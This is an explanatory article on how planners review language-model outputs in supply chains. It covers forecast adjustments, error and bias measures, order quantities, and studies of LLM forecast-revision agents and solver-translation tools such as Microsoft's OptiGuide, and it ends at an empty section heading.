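# Human review of language-model forecasts and plans in supply chains

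## How demand forecasts become supply plans, and where language models come in

A supply chain is the series of suppliers, factories, warehouses and shops that brings a product to its buyers. Most companies in the chain have to make, buy or ship goods before customers ask for them, so they forecast demand and plan from the forecast. For decades, statistical software has produced a first forecast, and employees called planners have checked it, changed it and turned it into orders. In the 2020s, companies began to add large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and respond in text. These models now revise forecasts, answer planners' questions, propose orders and describe possible futures, and companies expect people to check the results. This is hard partly because planning produces several numbers that look alike and mean different things.

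### One product through one month

Suppose a wholesaler stocks boxes of dishwasher tablets at its northern warehouse. The company forecasts and orders separately for each product at each location, a combination called an item (in the trade, a stock keeping unit, or SKU). It is March, and the wholesaler is planning for May. The supplier delivers five weeks after it receives an order, a delay called the lead time, so the wholesaler must place its May order before the end of March.

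Software projects the item's sales history forward. A common method, exponential smoothing, averages past sales with the most weight on recent weeks and can account for trends and seasonal patterns. Petropoulos, Akkermans and colleagues (2025), in *Operations & Supply Chain Management*, discuss it alongside regression, which relates demand to factors such as price, promotions and weather. Many companies now add machine learning. Venkatachalam (2025), in *Integrating AI and Ensemble Forecasting*, describes a system that forecasts demand for roughly 6,000 of a car maker's spare parts in more than 90 countries. It combines statistical methods with neural networks and boosted trees (long chains of small decision rules, each correcting the errors of the ones before). Language models write the system's reports, and the other methods produce its forecasts. The output of any of these forecasting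 methods is the baseline forecast, which a person or a language model may then change. For the tablets, the baseline is 100 boxes in each of four weeks.

The planner knows that a supermarket customer will discount the tablets in the third week, so she raises that week's forecast to 150. A change based on judgment or outside information is called an adjustment.

The forecast then goes to a meeting, part of a monthly routine that companies call sales and operations planning. *Sales and operations planning*, a chapter in the 2023 open textbook by Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, divides the routine into five steps. Departments share what they know, then agree on a consensus forecast. Operations draws up inventory, production and purchasing plans, senior managers amend them, and top management settles them. Marketing and sales provide information about promotions, product launches and new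 customers, operations about stock and capacity, and finance about cash flow. In some companies, finance can veto a plan.

They also bring their own interests. A sales manager with a bonus for units sold gains from a high forecast, because it puts more stock on the shelf. If the company sets sales targets from the forecast, the manager gains from a low one instead. Operations managers whose pay depends on costs also tend to prefer low forecasts. The textbook describes a 2009 case by Oliva and Watson, in which three departments at an electronics manufacturer each made their own forecast. The company gave everyone the same assumptions, weighted each department's forecast by its past accuracy, and allowed later changes only from people who could show data. Accuracy, measured as 100 percent minus the average percentage error, rose from 50 percent to almost 90 percent.

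At the wholesaler, sales argues that the discount will go very well, and the people at the meeting raise the third week's forecast from 150 boxes to 170. This brings the consensus forecast for May to 470 boxes. Operations adds 60 boxes of safety stock, a buffer against forecast errors and late deliveries, and subtracts the 130 boxes it expects to have on hand when the month begins. It then issues a purchase order for the remaining 400. A manufacturer would have more steps between forecast and order, since it must also fit production to its machines and workers.

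### What the sales history leaves out

The planner changed the baseline because the sales history didn't reflect the discount. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, from another open forecasting textbook, lists the usual things missing from the data: promotions, big sporting events, holidays, and recent events. Netstock's *Forecasts that need help*, a help page from an inventory software company, warns that the software will keep ordering for a customer who has left unless users lower the forecast by hand. During a strike, deliveries stop but the baseline doesn't change. A year later, the dip is part of the history, and a carelessly built seasonal model can forecast it again.

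Some of this can be done without a person. *Human judgment*, from the Kolassa textbook, notes that a company can record a promotion's discount, length and advertising as data, and that good statistical models for promotions exist. The case for judgment is stronger when the information is hard to record as numbers, such as a salesperson's impression that a customer's business is slowing.

Most forecasters combine judgment and statistics. *Choice under uncertainty*, from the same textbook, reports a 2015 survey of professional forecasters in which 16 percent relied on judgment alone, 29 percent on statistics alone, and 55 percent on a combination. Combining them does not reliably help. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over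 half of items.

### Scoring the forecast

To find out whether a change helped, the wholesaler has to keep the number from every stage and wait for May. These are the invented results, in boxes:

| | Baseline | After the planner | After the meeting | Actual demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Week 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 104 |
| Week 3 | 100 | 150 | 170 | 140 |
| Week 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
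| Mean absolute error | 15.5 | 8 | 13 | |
| Bias | −6.5 | +6 | +11 | |

The error in any week is the forecast minus demand, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. (Some companies subtract the other way round, which causes endless confusion.) Mean absolute error, or MAE, ignores the signs and averages the distances. With F for the forecast, D for demand and n for the number of weeks:

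MAE = (|F₁ − D₁| + … + |Fₙ − Dₙ|) / n

The baseline's mean absolute error is (8 + 4 + 40 + 10) / 4 = 15.5 boxes a week. Bias is the average of the errors with their signs kept, so errors in opposite directions cancel. For the baseline it is (8 − 4 − 40 + 10) / 4 = −6.5, which means the forecasts were on average 6.5 boxes a week too low.

A forecast can improve on one measure without improving on the other. The planner's adjustment cut the MAE by almost half, but the bias changed direction and stayed about the same size. *Error measures*, also from the Kolassa textbook, gives an example in which the unbiased forecast has the larger MAE. If demand alternates between 10 and 12, a flat forecast of 11 has no bias and an MAE of 1, while a forecast that follows the alternation but is always half a unit too low is biased and has an MAE of only 0.5.

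Bias matters because its effect on stock accumulates. The consensus forecast was 11 boxes a week too high for four weeks, so the wholesaler ends May with 104 boxes instead of the planned 60.

Forecast value added assigns the gain or loss in accuracy to the step that caused it:

Forecast value added = MAE before the step − MAE after the step

The planner's adjustment scores 15.5 − 8 = +7.5, and the meeting scores 8 − 13 = −5. Anyone who compared only the first and last forecasts would see an improvement of 2.5 and might credit the meeting with it. In *FVA*, Gilliland compares the method to testing a new drug. The comparison also applies to sample size. Four weeks of forecasts for one item are too few to tell a poor step from bad luck, so a company needs many more.

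A company that pools forecast errors across many items also has to account for differences in sales volume, since a mean absolute error (MAE) of 15 is excellent for an item that sells 2,000 a week and poor for one that sells 30. Many companies therefore divide each absolute error by actual demand and average the results, which gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), but this measure becomes extremely large when demand is close to zero.

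### Why the best order is not the forecast

Suppose the wholesaler also sells a holiday edition of the tablets, which it can order only once. It loses 6 in profit for each box it is short and 2 on each leftover box, which it has to sell off cheaply. Its forecast is 200 boxes, and demand is equally likely to be above or below that. How many should it order?

Think about adding one more box to the order. If demand turns out high enough to sell it, the wholesaler avoids a loss of 6; if not, it loses 2. While a sale is likely the extra box pays for itself, and as the order grows a sale becomes less likely. Write P for the probability that the order already covers all demand. The extra box stops paying when the expected gain equals the expected loss, that is, when 6 × (1 − P) = 2 × P. Solving for P gives:

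critical fractile = shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost) = 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75

So the wholesaler should order enough to have a 75 percent chance of covering demand. An order of 200, the median, gives it only a 50 percent chance. The extra amount it should order depends on how uncertain the forecast is. If demand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40, the best order is about 227. Shortages and leftovers would then cost about 102 on average, compared with about 128 for an order of 200.

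The forecast of 200 was sound, but 227 is still the better order, even though it would be biased upward by 27 boxes if scored as a forecast. With the costs reversed, the fractile would be 0.25 and the best order would fall to about 173, on the same forecast. The Kolassa textbook gives a more lopsided example, in which a baker makes bagels for 10 cents and sells them for $1.50. The fractile is 1.40 / 1.50, or about 93 percent, so a baker who expects to sell 500 should bake about 618.

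Planners sometimes confuse a demand forecast with the amount of stock they want to hold. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied four British-based companies that used ordinary statistical software, before language models. At the retailer, upward adjustments seemed to be ruining the forecasts, raising the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) from 32 to 65 percent. But the forecasters were often entering the stock they thought the company should hold. They might raise a forecast of 500 to 550 so that only extreme demand would empty the shelf, and still call it a forecast. A colleague who took 550 for expected demand could then add safety stock again. The forecasters had also never worked out what chance of running short was acceptable, so they could not know whether 550 was a sensible amount of stock.

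Orders are harder to calculate when goods carry over from week to week and arrive after a lead time, but the trade-off between shortage and surplus remains. Operations researchers have built this trade-off into fixed formulas that calculate an order from a demand estimate, a lead time and costs.

### Four jobs for a language model

Machine-learning forecasting, as the car maker uses it, turns numerical data into a demand figure for each item, which a planner can compare with actual sales a few weeks later. Language models do four jobs related to this narrow task, and only one of them produces output that a planner can score the same way.

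Language models can be used to revise a forecast. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, built at the travel company Trip.com and tried on ticket sales for a Chinese air route. A forecasting model called TimesFM produces the baseline, then a language model looks up holidays and past demand around them and changes the forecast for particular dates. A boosted-tree model can learn how a promotion affects sales only after someone has recorded a good number of past promotions as data, whereas a language model can start from a sentence in an e-mail. However, it cannot get the size of the effect from the e-mail, so it has to take that from similar past events or guess.

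A language model can translate a planner's question for a solver, which is software that finds the best plan for a stated objective, such as lowest cost, within stated constraints. For example, a planner might ask what it would cost if one retailer could receive goods from only one factory. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the language model turns that question into code, here a constraint that bars the other factories from shipping to the retailer. The solver computes a new plan, and the language model explains the difference in cost in words. The danger is that the language model mistranslates the question, so the solver returns a correct answer to a different one. MAE can't detect this mistake because it measures forecast error, and the translation involves no forecast.

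When a language model proposes an order, it makes the choice between shortage and surplus that a forecasting system leaves to someone else. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models such as Gemini 3 Flash the stock level, past demand and deliveries, the costs, and text such as a product description and the date. In one version, the language model also received the order that a formula recommended and could override it with another number. In another, the language model estimated demand and other unknowns, and the formula set the order. The description and date can matter a good deal, because a formula that uses only recent sales cannot allow for the end of the swimwear season. The forecast is the wrong standard for reviewing an order, because the order also reflects the choice between shortage and surplus. A planner who sees a proposed order of 227 beside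 a forecast of 200 may well make the order worse by cutting it.

The remaining job is writing scenarios. A scenario describes one possible future, such as a port closure in May that delays a competitor's tablets, and may include numbers and a probability. ASCM's *Use AI for Actionable Insights in Demand Planning*, an article by an Amazon area manager on a trade association's site, advises companies to use AI to simulate scenarios rather than make exact predictions. Older forecasting systems also express uncertainty, usually as a range based on the size of past errors. A scenario instead gives a chain of causes, which may be more useful to someone deciding what to prepare for. It is also much harder to check. Scenarios are written without assuming they will happen, and most don't, so there is often no outcome to compare them with.

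Companies can give several of these jobs to one agent, a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as databases and solvers. *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that the Chinese retailer JD.com has deployed. It breaks an operator's request into smaller tasks, picks existing tools or writes new ones, and returns a planning report. Such a report can contain a forecast, a solver's answer and a proposed order, and the planner has to check each differently.

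## How a language model revises a demand forecast

The simplest way to revise a forecast with a language model is to paste in the sales history, the baseline forecast and the latest news, and ask for new numbers. The planner then has to work out which numbers changed and why. The Trip.com system, which Liao and colleagues published in June 2026, avoids this by limiting the model to a few kinds of change and recording every change it makes.

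### One editable column

The system keeps the forecast in a table with a row for each day and four columns: the date, actual sales, the baseline forecast and the final forecast. The language model can change only the final forecast column, which starts as a copy of the baseline.

Before changing a forecast, the language model uses separate tools to retrieve past sales, look up holidays, and search a memory of earlier forecasts and how they turned out. The results go into a separate evidence store, so a search cannot alter the forecast by itself. The language model then writes a structured proposal that lists the event, the dates it affects, the direction of the change, the size of the change if there is an estimate, the evidence, and a confidence level. The confidence level rates the evidence and is not the probability that the revision is right. The instructions set it at 0.9 when two strong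 pieces of evidence agree, 0.7 for one strong piece, 0.5 for weak or indirect evidence, and 0.3 when a user's instruction is the only support.

To carry out a proposal, the language model picks from a few types of edit. It can multiply the forecast over a range of dates, add to it, or cap it. It can also replace the numbers for particular days, or apply a list of edits prepared earlier. Software then checks each edit and rejects any that would change the history or the baseline, or that falls outside the forecast period. It can also reject duplicate or conflicting edits. Accepted edits go into a log with their reasons and evidence.

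Other rules exist only as instructions to the language model, which is told to skip events that the baseline already covers, give concrete evidence for every edit, and check the log at the end for implausible effects. This matters to a reviewer because the model can overlook these rules, unlike the ones that software enforces. The published software checks also don't limit the size of an edit, so an increase of 200 percent can pass them.

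Once actual sales arrive, the system compares them with the baseline and the revised forecast and stores a lesson, which may be the ratio of sales to baseline or, if the revision made the forecast less accurate, a one-sentence criticism of it. The instructions give these lessons the highest priority, followed by ratios from past years and then what the user says. That order works well for holidays, which recur every year, but less well when a planner has just heard about a kind of promotion the company has never run.

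### A promotion note becomes a 20 percent increase

Suppose the wholesaler of dishwasher tablets installs a system like this, with weekly forecasts. On 18 May a supermarket customer writes that it will put the tablets on an end-of-aisle display from 6 to 12 July. The forecasting software has only the sales history, so its baseline for that week is 100 boxes.

The language model searches for earlier displays at the same customer and finds two. In October the baseline was 90 boxes and the wholesaler sold 106. In January the baseline was 110 and it sold 134. The ratios are 1.18 and 1.22, so the language model proposes multiplying the July week by 1.20. The software confirms that the dates lie inside the forecast period and that no other edit covers them. It writes 120 in the final column and adds an entry to the log:

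| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Aisle-end display at a supermarket customer |
| Source | Customer's e-mail of 18 May |
| Dates | 6–12 July |
| Edit | Multiply by 1.20 (100 boxes become 120) |
| Evidence | October display: 106 sold, baseline 90. January display: 134 sold, baseline 110 |
| Reason | Baseline shows no increase for the display |
| Confidence | 0.7 |

Liao and colleagues also state the process formally. After t steps, the workspace is

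Wₜ = (X, F_base, Fₜ, Eₜ, Aₜ)

Here X is the sales history, F_base is the baseline, Fₜ is the current final forecast, Eₜ is the evidence gathered so far, and Aₜ is the list of actions so far. At the start F₀ equals F_base, and E₀ and A₀ are empty. At each step the language model chooses an action aₜ from those that the checks allow, and a fixed rule T produces the next workspace:

Wₜ₊₁ = T(Wₜ, aₜ)

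A tool call adds to E, and an edit changes the forecast F. Each adds a line to the list A, while X and the baseline F_base don't change. The process ends when the language model stops it or reaches the step limit. In the tablets example, the edit changes one week of F from 100 to 120. Because the baseline is kept and A records every edit, a planner can later remove the increase or replay the whole revision.

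### The tests on one air route

Liao and colleagues tested the system on daily ticket sales for a popular air route in China, using a language model they do not name. The forecasts cover the 23 days from 1 February 2026, the last nine of which are the Spring Festival holiday. The researchers compared the revised forecast with the TimesFM baseline, which used only the sales history, and with Prophet, an older forecasting program that was also given the holiday dates.

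| | MAE, holiday | MAE, all 23 days |
|---|---|---|
| Revised by the language model | 101.59 | 119.17 |
| Prophet | 507.28 | 342.45 |
| TimesFM baseline | 857.28 | 530.25 |

The company multiplied all sales figures by an undisclosed constant before publishing them, so an MAE of 101.59 does not mean an average error of 101.59 tickets. The scaling does not change the ratios between errors, and the revised forecast's holiday error was a fifth of Prophet's and less than an eighth of the baseline's.

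TimesFM had forecast ordinary sales of 842 to 1,449 a day for the holiday, when sales on this route fall sharply. The language model replaced each day's forecast with the sales from the matching day of the 2025 festival, which ranged from 347 to 523. It did the same for the six days before the holiday.

Most of the gain came from copying last year's festival figures, aligned by the lunar calendar. A few lines of ordinary code could do the same, and Liao and colleagues did not compare the system with such code or with a human planner, who would be unlikely to forget the Spring Festival. But the language model identified the holiday, detected that the baseline had missed it, and chose comparable days without anyone having to write a rule for this route.

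A test on one route can show that the steps work together when the effect is large and has a clear precedent. Revising forecasts for goods is harder in some ways. Shoppers stock up during a promotion and buy less afterwards, so a good revision may have to raise the forecast for one week and lower it for the next. Promotions also differ in discount and display, whereas a holiday returns in much the same form. And a wholesaler has thousands of items, most of which sell as usual in a given week. The main danger with so many items is a needless revision, which a test built around a national holiday can't measure.

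A longer test covered 126 days and four holidays, from the end of December 2025 to 5 May 2026. The system gave each holiday to a separate run of the language model, which could read the workspace but not edit it. The main run collected the proposals and applied them through the usual checks. The revised forecast had the lowest error for all four holidays. For New Year, its MAE was 28, against 241 for Prophet. The gain over Prophet was smallest for the Qingming festival in April, when the MAE was 169 against Prophet's 199 and the language model changed only one of the three days.

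Over the full 126 days, however, Prophet was slightly better than the revised forecast, with an MAE of 183 against 186. Holidays make up 20 of those days. For the other 106, the published averages imply an MAE of about 205 for the revised forecast, 204 for the TimesFM baseline and 153 for Prophet. The language model barely changed the forecast for ordinary days, so the revised forecast kept the baseline's errors. If the company had put the same holiday numbers into Prophet's forecast, the overall MAE would have been about 142.

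The test of the memory was much smaller, covering three ordinary weeks in January 2026. After the first two weeks, the memory held ratios of sales to baseline of 1.025 and 1.181, which suggested that the baseline was falling further behind sales. The memory made the language model's forecast slightly worse in the second week, with an MAE of 176 against 172 without it, but better in the third, with 60 against 93. These two comparisons are not enough to establish whether the memory helps.

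### Labels before numbers

The tablets edit combines two judgments: that the display will raise sales, and that it will raise them by 20 percent. A reviewer might agree that sales will rise but doubt the amount. *JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, September 2026) describes a system that separates the two judgments.

A forecasting model, Chronos-2, first produces a baseline from past sales alone. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then labels the effect of each outside influence, such as a promotion or the weather, in each period. The five labels are −−, −, 0, + and ++, ranging from a strong downward effect to a strong upward one relative to the baseline. After labeling, the language model chooses a numerical adjustment for each combination of labels, so periods with the same combination get the same adjustment. The final forecast is the baseline plus that adjustment.

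The labels also change how the system learns. Suppose sales exceed the forecast in a rainy week with a promotion. The language model may have underrated the promotion or overrated the rain, and the error alone doesn't show which. JudgeCast therefore generates four alternative sets of labels after the fact, calculates the adjustment each would have produced, and compares them with the original. It stores the set whose adjustment comes closest to the actual error, provided that it beats making no adjustment. The stored labels would have led to a good adjustment, but Kwon and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove they are the true explanation.

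JudgeCast had the lowest error on all seven datasets in the main test. Compared with the strongest competitor on each, its mean absolute error was 6.5 percent lower on average. Its mean squared error, which squares each miss and so penalizes large ones more, was 16.7 percent lower. Six of the seven datasets concern electricity, though. The seventh is daily sales at ten stores of the drugstore chain Rossmann, and there the labels did not help by themselves:

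| Method, Rossmann sales | MAE |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2 baseline | 1,311 |
| Language model sets the adjustment directly | 1,249 |
| Labels first, no memory | 1,386 |
| Labels first, memory of its own successful decisions | 1,632 |
| Labels first, memory of reconstructed decisions (full JudgeCast) | 1,197 |

Without the memory, labeling first made the retail forecast worse than the baseline. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to days that have the same labels but need different adjustments. A reviewer may find "promotion: +" easier to judge than a number, but ease of review is separate from accuracy.

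The main test also omits a comparison with Chronos-2 when it receives the same outside influences as direct inputs. Kwon and colleagues ran that comparison separately on two electricity markets, and Chronos-2 was clearly more accurate on both. On German prices, its mean squared error was 73, against 159 for JudgeCast. JudgeCast was more accurate on both markets only after they shifted one of the inputs by 12 hours, so that its values no longer matched the right times. The language model's judgment seems most useful when the data are unreliable or the forecasting model can't make good use of them. On Walmart sales by item, where adding prices and events as inputs made Chronos-2 less accurate, JudgeCast improved on the baseline by less than 1 percent.

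### From the models of 2023 to newer tests

Unlike these two studies, *Human vs Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru, August 2023) compares language models with people. The people were 123 business graduate students who had taken a forecasting course and averaged about a year and a half of business experience. The models were ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bard, Bing and Llama 2. Both groups forecast sales for the next period from the same 24 sales histories, which came from an Australian maker of breakfast and health foods. They also received a statistical forecast, a yes-or-no indicator of a coming promotion, and a note on whether competitors' activity would help or hurt sales.

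The language models were not consistently more accurate than the students. After allowing for sales volume, ChatGPT-3.5's percentage error was about 15 points higher than the students', and Llama 2's was about 9 points higher. The differences for Bard, Bing and ChatGPT-4 were small enough to be due to chance. During promotions, the students' error rose by about 3 points, Llama 2's by about 21 and ChatGPT-3.5's by about 30. Some participants were given a statistical forecast that already included the promotion, but this did not reliably help the students or the models. The experiment had at most 24 forecasts from each model, so it could detect only large differences. All five models are now far out of date.

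Newer models use text much better. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025) gave language models an existing forecast and a piece of text, and asked them to correct the forecast only where the text mattered. The 71 tasks come from retail, energy, transport and other fields. The score compares the whole range of forecast outcomes with what happened, and lower is better. An older version of Chronos scored 0.492 by itself. The best corrections of its forecasts scored 0.167 with GPT-5.2 and 0.110 with both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

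In another test, Ashok and colleagues had the models explain how the text should affect the forecast and then make the forecast. They counted a forecast as improved if the text cut the error in the affected period by at least half. The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, gave a correct explanation and an improved forecast in 75 percent of tasks. In some of the rest, the explanation was correct but the forecast didn't improve enough, which Ashok and colleagues call the "Execution Gap". No wrong explanation led to an improved forecast. A planner who finds a wrong explanation therefore has good reason to reject the revision, but she still has to check the forecast itself when the explanation is correct.

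The benchmark's designers made sure that the text matters in every one of these tasks, but most of the messages a planner receives have no bearing on most items. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *ReasonCast*, using daily sales in 15,696 product categories at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba between November 2025 and May 2026. Their language model, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training, describes an event in fixed fields such as direction, size and peak, and Chronos-2 uses the description to produce the forecast. Total absolute error, as a percentage of total sales, fell by 3.29 percentage points in categories sensitive to holidays and by 1.25 points in those sensitive to big online sales events. But in quiet periods, using text every time raised the error by 1.68 points.

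ReasonCast therefore lets the language model skip the revision and leave the baseline unchanged, except during holidays and major sales. Only two of the 15 test weeks were quiet, but most weeks at an ordinary wholesaler are, so this option may be more useful there than in the test.

JD.com chose a different design, with no separate revision step. *TimeHF 2.0* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting model that takes in planners' written plans and experience together with the sales data. Running alongside the company's earlier model, it improved the accuracy of daily forecasts by about 18 percent nationally and 19 percent at distribution centers. That gain comes from the whole redesign, including better use of regional sales. JD.com needs more than 100 million forecast outputs a day, far too many for people to review one by one, so there is a strong case for putting accuracy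 ahead of a readable log. But a planner who doubts the effect of a note has no separate edit to inspect or undo. Han and colleagues leave explanations to a future version.

A company can also restrict the language model more tightly than Trip.com does. In *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026), a numerical model generates all the candidate forecasts, and the language model only evaluates them and selects one. This prevents the language model from inventing a 200 percent increase, but also from entering an unusual figure that a planner knows to be right.

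### Reviewing the tablets entry

With a log like Trip.com's, a planner can check the 20 percent increase piece by piece. She can open the customer's e-mail to see whether it concerns this item and whether the display is confirmed or only proposed. She can also check the timing. The language model has put the whole increase in the week of the display, 6 to 12 July, when shoppers buy. That may be the wrong week for a wholesaler. The supermarket has to fill the display beforehand, so some of the extra boxes will probably leave the warehouse the week before.

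To check the size of the increase, she can recalculate the two ratios and ask whether the earlier displays came with a discount. She also has to check which sales the 20 percent refers to. Here it comes from the wholesaler's total sales, so it applies to all 100 boxes. If it had come from the supermarket's own records, and the supermarket bought 40 of the 100 boxes, the right increase would be 8 boxes instead of 20.

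Double counting is easy to miss. If the forecasting software had a promotion calendar, the baseline might already be 120, and the edit would raise it to 144. A check for duplicate edits wouldn't catch this, because the first increase is in the baseline, not the log. The planner can catch it by comparing the baseline for the display week with the weeks around it.

Even Trip.com's published log has entries that a careful reader would question. According to one entry, the holiday lookup marks 15 to 23 February as working days before the festival, but according to the next, it marks the same dates as the festival itself. The second entry also covers nine days of 2026 with a reference period of only eight days in 2025, so a planner could reasonably ask where the ninth day's figure came from. The forecast was still much better than the baseline.

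A company that tests such a system on past months also has to check what information was available at the time. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) warns that a text dated before the forecast may not have been visible then, and that a language model may have been trained on information about the test period. The JudgeCast test uses Rossmann sales from 2013 to 2015, so its language model may have been trained on information about those years.

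Some errors pass all these checks. Kwon and colleagues looked at forecasts of American electricity prices that JudgeCast adjusted in the wrong direction or changed when they were already accurate. Similar past periods had generally supported those adjustments, so a reviewer with the same evidence might well have approved them.

Evidence that the language model never retrieved is the hardest to review. If the supermarket had written again on 25 May to postpone the display and the language model hadn't found that message, the entry would look the same. The list of actions includes the searches, so a planner could notice that none of them looked for later messages from the customer, but she would have to think of checking this herself. Review is even harder for weeks without any entry, because an empty log may mean either that nothing is going to happen or that the language model missed a promotion.

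A second language model could look for such gaps, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *The Forecast Critic*, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude and Llama models charts of artificial sales data with forecasts, told them when promotions would take place, and asked whether each forecast was reasonable. Every model did worst when past promotions had raised sales but the forecast showed no increase for the next one. In a related test without promotions, a human expert beat every model at judging forecasts with deliberate faults. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

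## How a planner's question becomes a new supply plan

A demand forecast is only one input to a supply plan, and planners often want to know what happens if another input changes. A planner might ask, "What if this supplier closes for two weeks?" To answer, a solver has to compute a new plan, but it accepts only code, which most planners can't write. Traditionally, a data scientist or engineer wrote it for them. Microsoft was early in using a language model to write the code instead. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's system, OptiGuide, which answers planners' questions about the delivery of servers to data centers.

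### From the question to the answer

Li and colleagues explain OptiGuide with an invented coffee company that has three suppliers, two roasteries and three cafes. The solver calculates how much to buy, roast and ship to meet every cafe's demand at the lowest total cost. Operations researchers call the objective and constraints together the formulation.

When a planner asks a question, the software sends it to the language model along with examples of earlier questions and the code that answered them. The language model writes a few lines of code that fit into the existing program and either change the data, such as a supplier's capacity, or add a constraint. A component called the safeguard checks the code and returns it for another try if it fails. Code that passes goes to the solver. "Why" questions work the same way. If a planner asks why roastery 1 buys from supplier 3, the code bans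 that purchase, and the solver works out how much more the next best plan costs. Questions about facts, such as last month's stock, need only a database query.

Errors can start with an ambiguous question. Li and colleagues give the example of a planner who asks whether a delivery can arrive "fifteen days earlier", which could mean earlier than today, the planned date or the deadline. A question about a two-week closure is just as vague, since the closure could start today or next month and may or may not affect goods already on the way. The planner can spot a wrong reading only if the answer includes the dates it is based on.

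Sometimes the formulation can't represent the planner's question. The coffee company's formulation doesn't divide the planning period into weeks, so if the planner asks about a two-week closure of supplier 3, a language model might close the supplier for the whole period. The solver would then find no plan, because the cafes need 230 units and the other two suppliers can provide only 200. The planner would see that the solver had failed, but she might conclude that the company can't get through a two-week closure.

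Errors in the code are harder to see. Li and colleagues observed code that ran smoothly but was completely wrong, for example because it matched names incorrectly. Suppose the code closes "Supplier A" but the database spells the name differently. If the program ignores names it doesn't recognize, the closure has no effect, and the planner reads that closing the supplier would cost nothing. The safeguard doesn't help here, because nothing crashed. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, reports that sending error messages back to the language model addresses only 21 to 31 percent of failures. In one test it cites, on problems that combine several parts, 91 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs gave the solver something it could solve, but only 0.5 percent had the right formulation.

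The solver is the most dependable stage because it does exactly what the code specifies. When no plan meets all the constraints, it reports that, which is useful to a planner. But some systems treat this report as an error to fix. *ORPilot* (2026) describes one that automatically sends such failures back to the language model for revision. The model could then resolve the failure by loosening the constraint that caused it, and the planner would see what looks like an ordinary plan.

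Finally, when the language model explains the new plan, it may misstate a cost or give a reason that the solver's output doesn't support. A planner can catch a misstated cost if the screen shows the solver's figures beside the text. This comparison won't reveal a wrong constraint, because the text and the figures will both be based on it.

### What Microsoft tested and reported

In 2023, Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on five kinds of problem, including the coffee company example, warehouse location and staff assignment. They grouped the questions into sets, usually of 10 to 30 close variants, and GPT-4 passed a set only if it answered every question in it correctly. If its code crashed, it got up to three tries.

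| Examples given to GPT-4 | Question sets passed |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Ten, from other question sets | 80–84% |
| Ten, from the same question set | 93% |

The scoring is strict, so the share of individual questions that GPT-4 answered correctly was probably higher. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions still matters, because planners facing a real disruption are likely to ask a question nobody has asked before.

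The published answer key also contains an error of the kind the test was meant to catch. One question is about a cafe's demand for light coffee rising by a given number of units, but the code in the key raises it by that percentage. For a cafe that needs 20 units, an increase of 10 would give 22 instead of 30. Both versions of the code run and give plausible results.

Language models now write code far better than GPT-4 did, which should reduce mistakes such as mismatched names. But better coding doesn't resolve ambiguity in a planner's question, such as what the planner means by "earlier".

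In July 2025, Simchi-Levi and colleagues described how Microsoft uses the technology. The system still ran on GPT-4 and was around 90 percent accurate. It supported only the most common what-if questions, a sensible limit given the 2023 results, and showed planners which types it could handle. The researchers estimate that it cut the time planners spent investigating delivery plans by about 23 percent and gave answers in minutes instead of days.

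A second tool compares each month's demand plan with the previous one. It writes an e-mail that lists the changes, who made them and why, and points out possible errors. Planners can now do this analysis alone in minutes. It used to take them about a week, often with help from data scientists and engineers.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues write that the faster answers are as accurate as the old ones. They give no accuracy figure for the old process, so readers can't check this. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft. An accuracy of 90 percent may well be as good as a hurried engineer's, but a planner who asks ten questions a week should still expect about one wrong answer, which probably won't look wrong.

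### The specialist who used to read the code

Li and colleagues report that before OptiGuide, answering a single what-if question took more than three operators to coordinate the investigation and an on-call engineer to inspect the resulting plan. *OptArgus* (2026) describes a similar process for building a new formulation. A manager explains the task, business specialists interpret it, operations researchers write the mathematics, and programmers turn it into code.

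Companies have good reason to shorten this chain, because it is slow and expensive, and people can misunderstand each other at every handover. Planners who have to wait days for an answer probably also ask fewer questions. But the engineer had to read the relevant constraints to answer the question, and she might have noticed that one was wrong. When a planner can run the question alone, the company loses this check without anyone having decided to remove it.

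The planner can't easily replace the engineer's check, because catching a wrong constraint requires both her knowledge of the supplier's contract and the engineer's knowledge of the code. *VeriSimpl* (2026) warns that a wrong formulation can look very similar to the right one, and that the user is left to do all the checking. Microsoft has not published how many mistakes its engineers used to catch, so the size of the loss is unknown.

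What-if questions limit the danger somewhat, because the language model changes only a few lines of a formulation that engineers have already built and tested. Simchi-Levi and colleagues have also begun to explore letting the language model write the whole formulation, which would leave the planner without either the engineer or the tested formulation. They found that the model could handle simple supply chains but could not reliably handle industrial ones, and they acknowledge that tools to validate a complete formulation written by a language model do not yet exist.

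Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *OR-License*, published in October 2026, tested eleven models on 31 industrial cases, using the clients' original documents and hidden checks of whether each plan was workable. When their plans were workable, several models beat the human experts on the stated objective. But none matched the experts on the benchmark's measure of deployment-adjusted quality. The models seem better at optimizing the stated objective than at meeting all of the client's requirements.

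### JD.com's planning agent

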